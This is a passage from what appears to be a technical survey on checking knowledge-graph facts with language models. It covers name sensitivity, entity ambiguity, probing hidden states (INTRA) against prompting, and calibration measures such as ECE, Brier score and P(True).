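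Drug names are a practical case, because most medicines have a generic name and one or more brand names. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped generic and brand names in two sets of medical exam questions, and models' scores fell by 1% to 10%. The questions are multiple-choice and many need more than one fact, so the result is weak evidence about single triples.

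Generic names also contain clues that brand names often lack. Atenolol ends in "-olol", the usual ending for beta blockers, while its brand name, Tenormin, has no such clue. In Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), the institute's own model, Olmo 3, showed little sign of knowing anything specific about 51% to 59% of the drugs tested. For another 12% to 18%, it seemed to rely on part of the name. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* reports a similar reliance on names when models identify the ingredients of Chinese medicines.

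Because of that reliance, a checker could accept a false triple about a drug that doesn't exist if the name sounds right. *What's in a Name?* (2026) compared invented drug names that had genuine endings with plain nonsense words, and models answered "Yes" more often to the invented drugs. Some models treated "tablecillin" as a plausible medicine.

The machine formats that graphs use for names may cause trouble too. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) studied a related problem, the clumsy sentences produced by inserting names into fixed templates in languages other than English. They gave Llama 2 7B the start of each sentence and checked whether it ranked the right ending above up to 50 wrong ones. Translating whole sentences instead of filling templates raised the model's score from 0.58 to 0.67 in Czech and from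 0.55 to 0.79 in Indonesian, but made no difference in Spanish.

Changing the form of the subject's name had no significant effect in their analysis. Russian Wikidata lists Tolstoy as "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", and putting such names in the normal order improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the relation. This suggests that word order and punctuation within a name matter less than whether the sentence is clear. The result may not apply to underscores or run-together words, and it certainly does not apply to a bare identifier such as Q42, which helps only a model that has memorised which entity it stands for.

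### One name, several entities

The opposite problem is a shared name, such as Michael Jordan. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from 2022 to 2024 on 49 names that can mean a company or something else, such as Amazon, Jaguar and Boeing. When asked for the gender of Amazon, Mixtral replied that Amazon.com is a company and has no gender. On average, the models chose the intended meaning 80% of the time when the prompt gave only the name, and 90.5% when it also gave the type, as in "company Apple". When the intended meaning was not the one the model favoured, these figures fell to 74.5% and 85.1%. The favoured meaning was generally the one with the more popular Wikipedia page.

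Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found the same bias towards the famous entity in GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge base that a language model wrote.

Sedova and colleagues then turned each model's own answers into yes-or-no questions. Llama 3 70B confirmed everything it had said about more than 80% of the names. Mistral 7B failed to do so for over 30% of them under its favoured meaning and 60% under the other. When asked to explain a "no", GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that date as his birthday. The questions stated the type of entity, so ambiguity can't be the main cause of these denials, which show that a verdict can be unstable even when the name is clear. The researchers didn't check whether the original answers were true, so the denials are not necessarily false rejections.

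Adding the type to the prompt is an easy precaution, because most knowledge graphs record it. Semenov and Sennrich also suspect that this information helped in their tests, where Google Translate sometimes made clear that a title such as "The Pianist" was a film.

### Asking under several names

Another precaution is to ask about the same triple under several names and compare the verdicts. If the model accepts that David Guetta is a DJ but rejects the same fact for his alias Jack Back, at least one verdict is wrong, and a person should check the fact. Agreement is less informative, because a model that has learned a wrong birth date for Guetta may confirm it under both names, particularly if it shares facts across names, as the frequency results suggest.

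Asking the extra questions would be quick, since three verdicts from memory would take about a second at most at the speeds Shami and colleagues measured for small models. Finding the names is harder, because Wikidata lists aliases for many entities, but a machine-written knowledge base may contain entities that Wikidata lacks. Short aliases also bring back the problem of shared names. In *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, only 3.5% of 1,122 aliases fitted more than one subject, but these affected 17% of the subjects.

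The checker also needs a rule for combining the verdicts from different names. Accepting a fact if any name passes gives false facts more chances to get through. A checker that rejects 88% of false facts under each of two names might reject as few as 76% under both. Requiring every name to pass would let fewer false facts through but reject more true ones.

The nearest thing to a measurement of this remedy is KaRR, a score that Dong and colleagues developed for facts already known to be true. For a subject s, relation r and object o, it is

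KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) )

P(o | s, r) is the probability that the model produces the object when given the subject and the relation, combined over many names for each part. The first ratio measures how much the relation raises that probability, and the second measures how much the subject raises it. A model that outputs "America" for everyone's birthplace scores low because its answer hardly depends on the subject.

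Dong and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, using true facts and false ones built from the wrong answers the model was most likely to give. A test with a single prompt counted 3.8% of each group as known, so it did not separate true facts from false ones. Averaging over many names and wordings counted 7.5% of the true facts and none of the false ones. KaRR counted 16.9% of the true facts and 1.9% of the false ones. These results are encouraging for repeated checks, but the experiment varied names and wordings together, so it doesn't show how much the names contributed. KaRR also needs the model's output probabilities and was unreliable with fewer than four samples per fact.

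Replacing an alias with the Wikipedia title may achieve much of the benefit with a single question. When Pythia-12B got a question wrong under another name, switching to the title corrected the answer 10% of the time in the smaller RedirectQA and 29% of the time in the PopQA pilot. Switching from the title to another name corrected only 6% and 8% of wrong answers. When only one of the two names led to the right answer, it was the title in 65% of cases in RedirectQA and 82% in the pilot, so when the verdicts conflict, a program should probably use the one for the title.

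## INTRA: asking the model versus reading its internal signals

The checks described so far mostly take the model's written reply as its verdict. A program that runs an open model can also use the numbers the model computes while it processes a claim, which may contain information missing from the reply. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared both approaches in March 2026. They tested 18 methods on nine sets of claims, using three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B from 2024, and Phi-4 mini from 2025. Their own method, INTRA, did best on average. With Llama 3.1, it did as well as asking the same model with search results in the prompt, but with the other two models it did much worse than asking with search results.

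### Three ways to extract a judgement

The simplest way to check a claim against a model's own knowledge is to ask the model. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave the model ten worked examples and had it write one or two sentences of explanation before it answered TRUE or FALSE. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number, or use P(True), the probability that the model assigns to the word "True".

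We can also measure the probability of the sentence under the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. If the training text was mostly accurate, false sentences should tend to be less probable.

Hidden states offer a more direct look inside the model. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers collect the hidden states for claims they know to be true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart.

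A question from *Inside-Out* shows how far these methods can disagree. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both right, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
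| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

ROC-AUC, the main measure in the INTRA study, shows how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. Here, two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The probability of producing the answer gets three pairs right, or 38%, because "Volvo Buses", a right answer, had the lowest probability of all six. P(True) gets five and a half, or 69%, and the probe gets all eight. For a whole dataset, the calculation pairs every true claim with every false one.

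A high ROC-AUC doesn't show where to set the cut-off between accepting and rejecting. The probe ranked the six answers perfectly, yet a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both of the right ones. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found this problem when they repeated an earlier experiment with OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model. They trained a probe on simple template sentences and tested it on statements that the model had written. Its ROC-AUC was 77%, but its accuracy was only 64%. Accuracy rose to 73% when they used some of the model's statements to choose a new cut-off. Calibration, meaning whether a statement scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being true, is a separate question.

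If a method returns only "true" or "false", all claims with the same verdict tie, and its ROC-AUC equals its balanced accuracy, the average of s and c. The prompt that Vazhentsev and colleagues used asks for this kind of verdict, so the figures for asking the model are probably balanced accuracies. That puts asking at a disadvantage, because a method with graded scores can also raise its ROC-AUC by correctly ranking claims that share a verdict.

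### Why a true sentence can be improbable

The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on much more than whether the sentence is true. "Stevland Hardaway Judkins is a singer" is as true as "Stevie Wonder is a singer", but the unusual name makes it far less probable. Longer sentences are also usually less probable, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that this score reflects confidence in a claim's wording rather than in the claim itself. A true fact about an obscure subject can also get a low probability because the model never learned it.

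Averaging over a sentence's tokens removes most of the effect of its length but not the effect of rare names. In the INTRA study's results for Llama 3.1, such an average did slightly worse than the plain sentence probability.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to cancel these effects by scoring the same claim twice, once after a description of true statements and once after a description of false ones:

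evidence = log P(claim | "true" description) − log P(claim | "false" description)

A rare name lowers both terms, and if it lowers them equally, the difference stays the same. On English statements, this contrast reached a ROC-AUC of 77.8%, compared with 72.5% for the plain probability and 74.4% for a version of P(True) that also takes the probability of "False" into account. Over eight languages, the contrast and P(True) scored about the same, at 68.9% and 69.4%, while the plain probability averaged 64.4%. Much of the weakness of sentence probability therefore seems to come from wording and word frequency, not from a lack of knowledge in the model.

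### How INTRA works

INTRA is a probe that uses hidden states from many tokens and layers. For each layer it uses, it weights the hidden state of every token in the claim and combines them into one list of numbers, which has the same length for short and long claims. A classifier turns each layer's list into a score. INTRA then puts the scores on a common scale, since one layer's scores may be higher than another's, and combines them into a single score for the claim.

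With Llama 3.1, INTRA uses layers 11 to 22 out of 32 and reaches an average ROC-AUC of 77.7%. When Vazhentsev and colleagues used only the earliest layers, the average fell to 65.3%. It was 68.0% with only the last layers and 74.4% with layer 16 alone. The best layers may depend on the type of claim, however. In the OPT-6.7B experiment, the last layers worked better than the middle ones on the statements the model had written itself.

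The training claims came from the PopQA questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered them, a larger Llama model turned each question and answer into a sentence, and an automatic comparison with the reference answer determined the label. Vazhentsev and colleagues used different subjects and question templates in the test set. Once trained, INTRA takes 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.25 seconds for asking the model and 0.95 seconds for asking it with search results.

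### How the methods compare

Each cell gives the average ROC-AUC in percent over all nine datasets, then the average without PopQA. The second average covers only datasets that INTRA was not trained on.

| Model | Sentence probability | Asked | INTRA | Asked with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 / 70.8 | 74.7 / 74.9 | 77.7 / 76.2 | 77.7 / 78.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 69.0 / 68.2 | 72.2 / 73.0 | 72.8 / 71.1 | 78.2 / 78.5 |
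| Phi-4 mini | 66.4 / 65.8 | 69.1 / 70.0 | 69.5 / 67.6 | 76.5 / 76.4 |

INTRA beats asking the model by three points with Llama 3.1 but by less than one point with each of the other models. Without PopQA, the dataset INTRA trained on, asking beats INTRA by about two points on both Ministral and Phi-4 mini. INTRA's advantage on those two models therefore comes entirely from PopQA, even though the test subjects were new. INTRA ties with search only on Llama 3.1. On Phi-4 mini, it trails search by seven points and also scores below three older probes.

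Earlier comparisons favoured probes more clearly. Mahaut and colleagues tested eight open models from 2023 on true and altered triples and found that probes were the most reliable method. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe ranked answers better than P(True) for every model and relation tested, by 14% on average for Llama 3 8B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on factual recall and logical reasoning, probes improved ROC-AUC by 9 to 15 points over open models' stated confidence.

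In the INTRA study, the method that asked the model was stronger than a bare question because it included ten examples and a short explanation. The probes in *Inside-Out* also had an easier task than INTRA, because they were trained and tested on the same four relations, such as spouse and manufacturer, while INTRA was tested on eight datasets unlike its training data.

### A larger memory against a small model with search

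Vazhentsev and colleagues gave the same closed-book prompt to GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025. It averaged 84.0%, more than six points above Llama 3.1 with search. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each dataset. All columns except the last are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Claims | Sentence probability | Asked | INTRA | Asked with search | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure and popular subjects) | 78.2 | 72.8 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
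| AVeriTeC (claims examined by fact-checkers) | 67.4 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| UHead (popular subjects, from Mistral 7B) | 69.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 72.7 | 87.0 |
| Cities (templates) | 95.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Common Claims (from GPT-3) | 65.0 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 80.3 |
| Companies (templates) | 74.9 | 89.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| CounterFact (templates) | 70.1 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 90.8 |
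| WildHallucinations (long answers by Llama 3.1) | 70.0 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| X-Fact (25 languages) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |

GPT-4.1 beat Llama 3.1 with search on eight of the nine datasets, by between 1 and 17 points. But search had not helped Llama 3.1 on seven of those datasets, and on WildHallucinations it had lowered the score by almost three points. The comparison there is in effect between a large model's memory and a small model's. A search that returned more useful pages might have closed part of the gap, and the study gives no score for GPT-4.1 with search. Retrieval had mixed effects on Llama 3.1 in FactCheck too.

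Search did help on AVeriTeC (by 11.5 points) and X-Fact (by 21.4), the two datasets of claims that fact-checkers had examined. These claims are often about news and politics, which a model is less likely to have learned than the location of a city. On X-Fact, Llama 3.1 with search beat GPT-4.1 by more than ten points. Some of the advantage from search may be circular, because searching for a well-known claim can return the fact-checker's own article.

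For a knowledge graph of encyclopedic facts, the results suggest that switching to a larger model would help more than adding this kind of search to a small one. The following estimates assume that 90% of the graph's facts are true, and that each model accepts true facts and rejects false ones at the same rate, equal to its average score when asked. About 96.4% of the facts Llama 3.1 accepted would be true, compared with 97.9% for GPT-4.1. About 25% of the facts Llama 3.1 rejected would be false, compared with 37% for GPT-4.1.

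### Obscure subjects and other languages

Vazhentsev and colleagues split the PopQA claims into five groups by the subject's popularity. INTRA scored highest in every group, and the differences were statistically significant. Among the other methods, asking the model did best on the most obscure subjects but lost its advantage as popularity rose. Sentence probability did poorly on obscure subjects and improved with popularity, as one would expect if rare names lower the probability of any sentence that contains them.

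No method did well on non-English claims without search. The small models refused to answer or did something similar in up to 58% of cases, which leaves the checker with nothing to rank. Llama 3.1's score of 51.9% on X-Fact is barely above guessing. Search results may have helped partly by getting the model to answer at all.

Only five of the 25 languages in X-Fact had enough claims for separate results, and the best method varied among them.

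| Language | Best method | Its ROC-AUC | Average of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | Claim-conditioned probability | 71 | 63 |
| Tamil | Average token probability | 69 | 60 |
| Indonesian | Claim-conditioned probability | 67 | 57 |
| Georgian | INTRA | 64 | 55 |
| Portuguese | Sentence probability | 59 | 55 |

Claim-conditioned probability refines sentence probability by using a second model to discount uncertainty about wording. Vazhentsev and colleagues take these results as a reason to choose a different method for each language. That seems premature, because they picked each language's best method and measured its lead on the same claims, so some of each lead is probably luck.

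The X-Fact claims also differ from one language to the next, so it is hard to tell whether the language or the subject matter causes the trouble. Srey and colleagues avoided this by using translations of the same statements. Their contrastive score still fell from 77.8% in English to 60.1% in Thai and 58.1% in Hindi. P(True) fell less, from 74.4% in English to 62.8% in Thai and 64.0% in Hindi. The contrastive score was therefore the best method in English but not in Thai or Hindi.

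### Truth or familiarity?

INTRA's best result outside the template datasets is 89.3% on PopQA, where it beat GPT-4.1. It may have done well there because the probe had learned to recognise when Llama 3.1 was guessing. The claims are Llama 3.1's own answers, and about three quarters of them appear to be false. If most of its answers about unfamiliar subjects are wrong, a probe can do well by detecting unfamiliarity, without any information about the right answer.

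Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea on 12,293 questions built from Wikidata triples. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and sorted the wrong answers into two kinds by how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed little, the answer was probably a guess with no real connection to the subject, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of a little-known person. If it changed a lot, the model was drawing on something it had learned about the subject. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, because it has often seen the two names together.

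The best probe for Llama 3 8B had a ROC-AUC of 93% when separating correct answers from the guesses, but only 69% when separating them from the errors based on associations. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 92% and 63%. The probability of the answer was no better than chance at detecting the association errors, with a ROC-AUC of 49% for Llama 3 and 46% for Mistral. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

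Association errors, the harder kind, are also more common for famous subjects. In the most popular of Cheang and colleagues' three groups of subjects, Llama 3 answered 52% of the questions correctly, and association errors made up 14% of its answers, or nearly a third of its mistakes. In the least popular group, they made up about 1% of its mistakes. A probe could therefore miss many of the errors about well-known people and places.

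Obscure subjects pose the opposite risk, because a probe that relies on unfamiliarity would tend to reject true triples about them. When a model writes a triple about an unfamiliar subject, the triple is often wrong, so unfamiliarity is a useful warning. But a triple about the same subject that a volunteer added to Wikidata is probably true. Anyone using a probe on a human-made graph would therefore need to test it on facts from that graph.

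Familiarity can't explain all of INTRA's results. Cities contains one true and one false sentence about each city, so a city's familiarity would not help to tell the true sentence from the false one, yet INTRA scored 99%. CounterFact has a similar design, and INTRA scored 79.1% on it.

A probe may also pick up clues from the wording of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen2.5 models from 2024 to predict whether the model would answer a question consistently. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only the words in the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a probe on an early layer did no better than this classifier. At their best layer, the probes beat it in all 11, which supports INTRA's use of later layers. *Geometry of Confabulation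 and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found only a small benefit from using hidden states to predict whether small models would answer correctly. They improved accuracy by at most about three points over features of the prompt.

### Template claims, machine labels and access to the model

Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that the older template-made datasets have become unreliable tests. Researchers have used them so often that new methods may be fitted to them, and the claims may have leaked into the models' training data. As evidence, they cite mass-mean probing, a 2023 method that scored 99.9% with Llama 3.1 on Cities, the dataset its inventors introduced it on, but only 56.3% on WildHallucinations.

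Their other results weaken this evidence. The same method scored only 58% on Cities with Ministral, and on Phi-4 mini it had the highest average of all the small-model methods without search. Cities may be easy, since most models have learned which country a large city is in. Almost every approach that did well anywhere also did well on Cities.

Servedio and colleagues describe other weaknesses of template-made claims. Some falsehoods are absurd, such as the claim that zebras fly. Others are easy because there are few possible answers, such as whether an element is normally a solid, a liquid or a gas. A probe that works on such claims may fail on the subtler errors in a machine-written graph. Probes might transfer better between types of claim in larger models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked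 on the other four, but not on sycophantic lies.

The newer datasets have problems too, because machines supplied some of the labels. For WildHallucinations, a program called FActScore used a language model to compare each claim with written evidence. Another model removed claims that were too vague to check, which cut about half of X-Fact and UHead. Mistakes in the machine labels could make a good checker look worse than it is, or favour a checker that makes the same mistakes as the labelling model. AVeriTeC has careful human labels, but only 349 of its claims remained after filtering, so differences of a few points there mean little.

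INTRA also needs access to a model's weights and thousands of labelled claims, whereas anyone can ask GPT-4.1 a question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) proposes training a model to state its probe's score in words, so that users can get the score with an ordinary question even when a service returns only text and doesn't expose hidden states. But only someone who can train the model can do this, so users of a closed model would have to rely on its developer.

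## How far the model's confidence can be trusted

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of a checker's scores. Anyone who wants to accept facts automatically also needs to know how often facts with a given score are true. A checker is well calibrated if these rates match its scores, so that about 90% of the facts it scores at 0.9 are true. Some models are close to well calibrated before chat training, but chat models are usually overconfident. No published study seems to have measured the calibration of closed-book verdicts on triples.

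### Ten verdicts and two measures

Suppose a checker scores ten triples, and each score is its probability that the triple is true.

| Score | Facts | True facts | Share true | Gap between score and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

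ECE = Σ (facts in group / all facts) × |share true in group − average score in group|

Here it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.35. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (4 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.15² + 4 × 0.75²) / 10 = 0.23

Lower is better for both. A program that always says 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

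This checker has a ROC-AUC of 100% because it scores every true fact higher than every false one, but it assigns 0.75 to four facts that are all false.

A program that scores all ten facts 0.6 has the opposite problem. Six of the ten are true, so its ECE is zero, but its scores don't separate true facts from false ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. The program's Brier score is 0.24, almost the same as the first checker's.

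The two measures also give conflicting results on real models. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on trivia questions. The paper's method had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.090 for a score based on the likelihood of the answer. But it ranked answers worse, with a ROC-AUC of 62% against 77%, and had a worse Brier score, 0.208 against 0.163.

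### Where P(True) comes from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. They mainly tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and no chat training.

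One test paired each question with its right answer and with a random wrong one, much as other researchers make false triples by swapping parts of true ones. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when it gave very high or very low probabilities.

It was harder for the model to judge its own answers. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonable, and the answers that the largest model scored above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than ranking. Models of every size could judge smaller models' answers more easily than their own, which is another reason to doubt a generator that checks its own triples.

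Other results in the paper limit the claim in its title. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. The models were better at weighing options against each other than at deciding whether any of them was right. The researchers also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would know the answer. These predictions were well calibrated on trivia, which the models had been trained on, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

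A version of the model trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a confidence of 99% becomes 86%.

Later studies mostly confirm that training a model to chat damages calibration, but they are less encouraging about repairing it. Abbasli and colleagues fitted a temperature to likelihood-based scores on trivia questions, and it barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. There was less error to correct in these models, since their ECE started at only 0.04 to 0.10. Platt scaling, which also shifts the scores up or down, cut Llama's error from 0.046 to 0.013 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.090 to 0.232.

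### What instruction tuning changes

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) compared the base versions of six open models from 2024 and 2025 with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been further trained to follow requests. The comparison used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

The researchers first read off the probabilities that each model gave to the options A to D. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the tuned ones. It rose to 0.220 when the tuned models were also given the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. The tuned models were slightly more accurate than the base models (73% against 68%), but their probabilities were much less reliable.

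Next, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed each of the four options in turn and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. This is closer to a closed-book check, because the model judges one proposed answer at a time, although it still sees the other options. Exactly a quarter of the proposed answers are right. The table gives the ECE of P(True). The tuned models used the chat format, with the proposed answer either in the model's own message or in the user's.

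| Model | Base | Tuned, answer in model's message | Tuned, answer in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.192 |
| Average | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

When the answer was in the model's message, tuning raised every model's error, but by very different amounts, from 0.027 to 0.113 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.043 to 0.318 for Gemma 3 27B. A program that called every option certainly true would have an error of 0.75, and the tuned Gemma 3 4B was not far from that. Even the base models don't fully support the claim that models know what they know, since three of the six had errors above 0.13.

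The models' stated confidence was worse. When they gave a percentage, the average error was 0.393 for the base models and 0.608 for the tuned ones in the chat format. When they chose from seven grades between "very low" and "very high", the errors were 0.340 and 0.501. P(True) is therefore probably a better choice than asking for a percentage if the model's output probabilities are available, at least with models like these.

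### The same answer in two messages

The last two columns of the table come from an experiment on what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. The question and the proposed answer stay the same, but the answer appears either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own reply. The table gives the average increase in percentage points.

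| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2, multiple choice | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

This bias towards answers in the model's own message is the reverse of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would have favoured answers in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model takes having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good. But the model had not chosen most of these answers, since the researchers put all four options into its message in turn. The bias therefore depends on which message the answer appears in.

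Wording may also contribute. In the prompts for percentages and verbal grades, the question about correctness changes from "your answer" to "the answer", so those two columns combine the effect of the message with any effect of this change in wording.

The models were overconfident even when the answers appeared in the user's message. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 135% and 243% in the user's message, and to between 198% and 315% in the model's. A checker this overconfident could accept several capitals for the same country.

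Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence improved calibration. The average ECE of P(True) fell from 0.288 to 0.190, about halfway back to the base models' level. For verbal grades, the average fell from 0.501 to 0.240, which is better than the base models' 0.340.

These gains call for caution because almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have reduced the ECE. The models were overconfident, and three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. A program that assigned 25% confidence to every answer would have a perfect ECE and a Brier score of 0.1875. Even with the remedy, four of the six tuned models had a P(True) Brier score worse than 0.1875. On a graph where 90% of the facts are true, a general drop in confidence could make calibration worse.

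None of these tests used triples, so applying the result to triples is an inference. MMLU without options is the closest case, because the model is given one question and one answer, and the effect on P(True) there was only half as large. An ordinary closed-book check already puts the triple in the user's message, so the bias is a risk mainly when someone has a model write triples and then asks in the same conversation whether they are right. Starting a new conversation for the check takes almost no effort, but it doesn't remove mistakes in the weights.

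### Hard questions and easy ones

An average across tests can hide overconfidence on some and underconfidence on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles, the hardest of the ordinary tests, and most were underconfident on the easy science trivia and reading comprehension tests. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

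Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test designed to vary only difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model then guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. For the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

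Part of the explanation is statistical. If confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. This advantage may not carry over to triples. A model can infer from a LifeEval question that a 1-year margin is harder to hit than a 20-year one and work out a probability, but a triple about a minor official doesn't indicate how little the model has learned about that person.

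If the effect applies to triples, a checker's confidence would be too high for obscure subjects and too low for famous ones. A single correction fitted to the whole graph could then make confidence right on average but still wrong for each group. Fitting a separate correction for each group would be safer, but would need more labelled facts.

Stated percentages are also coarse. The chat models in the LifeEval test gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, and the reasoning models did so in 61%. A user who wants to accept only the most certain tenth of the facts in a graph may find that a third of them have the same score.

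Widespread misconceptions could plausibly be another weak point, but the evidence from Abbasli and colleagues is poor. They report that their method's ECE for GPT-4o rose from 0.006 on trivia to 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular false beliefs. They attribute this to the model confidently repeating those beliefs. However, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, was only 0.2%. Nearly all the answers must therefore have counted as correct, and the large ECE would have to come from too little confidence.

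### Turning a contrast into a probability

Srey and colleagues also turn their contrastive score, the difference in a claim's log-likelihood after descriptions of true and of false statements, into a probability. They treat the score as evidence and apply Bayes' rule, which needs the base rate b:

probability that the claim is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(evidence + log(b / (1 − b))))

Suppose the model assigns a claim twice the probability after a description of true statements as after a description of false ones. The claim then has a 67% chance of being true if 50% of the claims being checked are true, and a 95% chance if 90% are.

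Errors that affect both likelihoods equally cancel out, which could improve calibration. Srey and colleagues derive an upper limit for a version of the calibration error that squares the gaps and then takes the root of their average:

calibration error ≤ (σ / 2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

σ is the spread of the error in each log-likelihood, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. With σ = 1, the limit is 0.35 if ρ = 0 and 0.11 if ρ = 0.9. The formula assumes that both errors have the same average and spread and that the base rate is correct.

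The tests of the method used 48,680 short statements in eight languages, about half of them true, and 12 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version. For comparison, the table includes the version of P(True) that also uses the probability of "False". Each cell gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

| Language | Contrast | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 / 0.231 | 0.236 / 0.266 |
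| Hindi | 0.060 / 0.248 | 0.163 / 0.276 |
| Thai | 0.064 / 0.246 | 0.163 / 0.274 |
| Average of eight | 0.115 / 0.241 | 0.206 / 0.269 |

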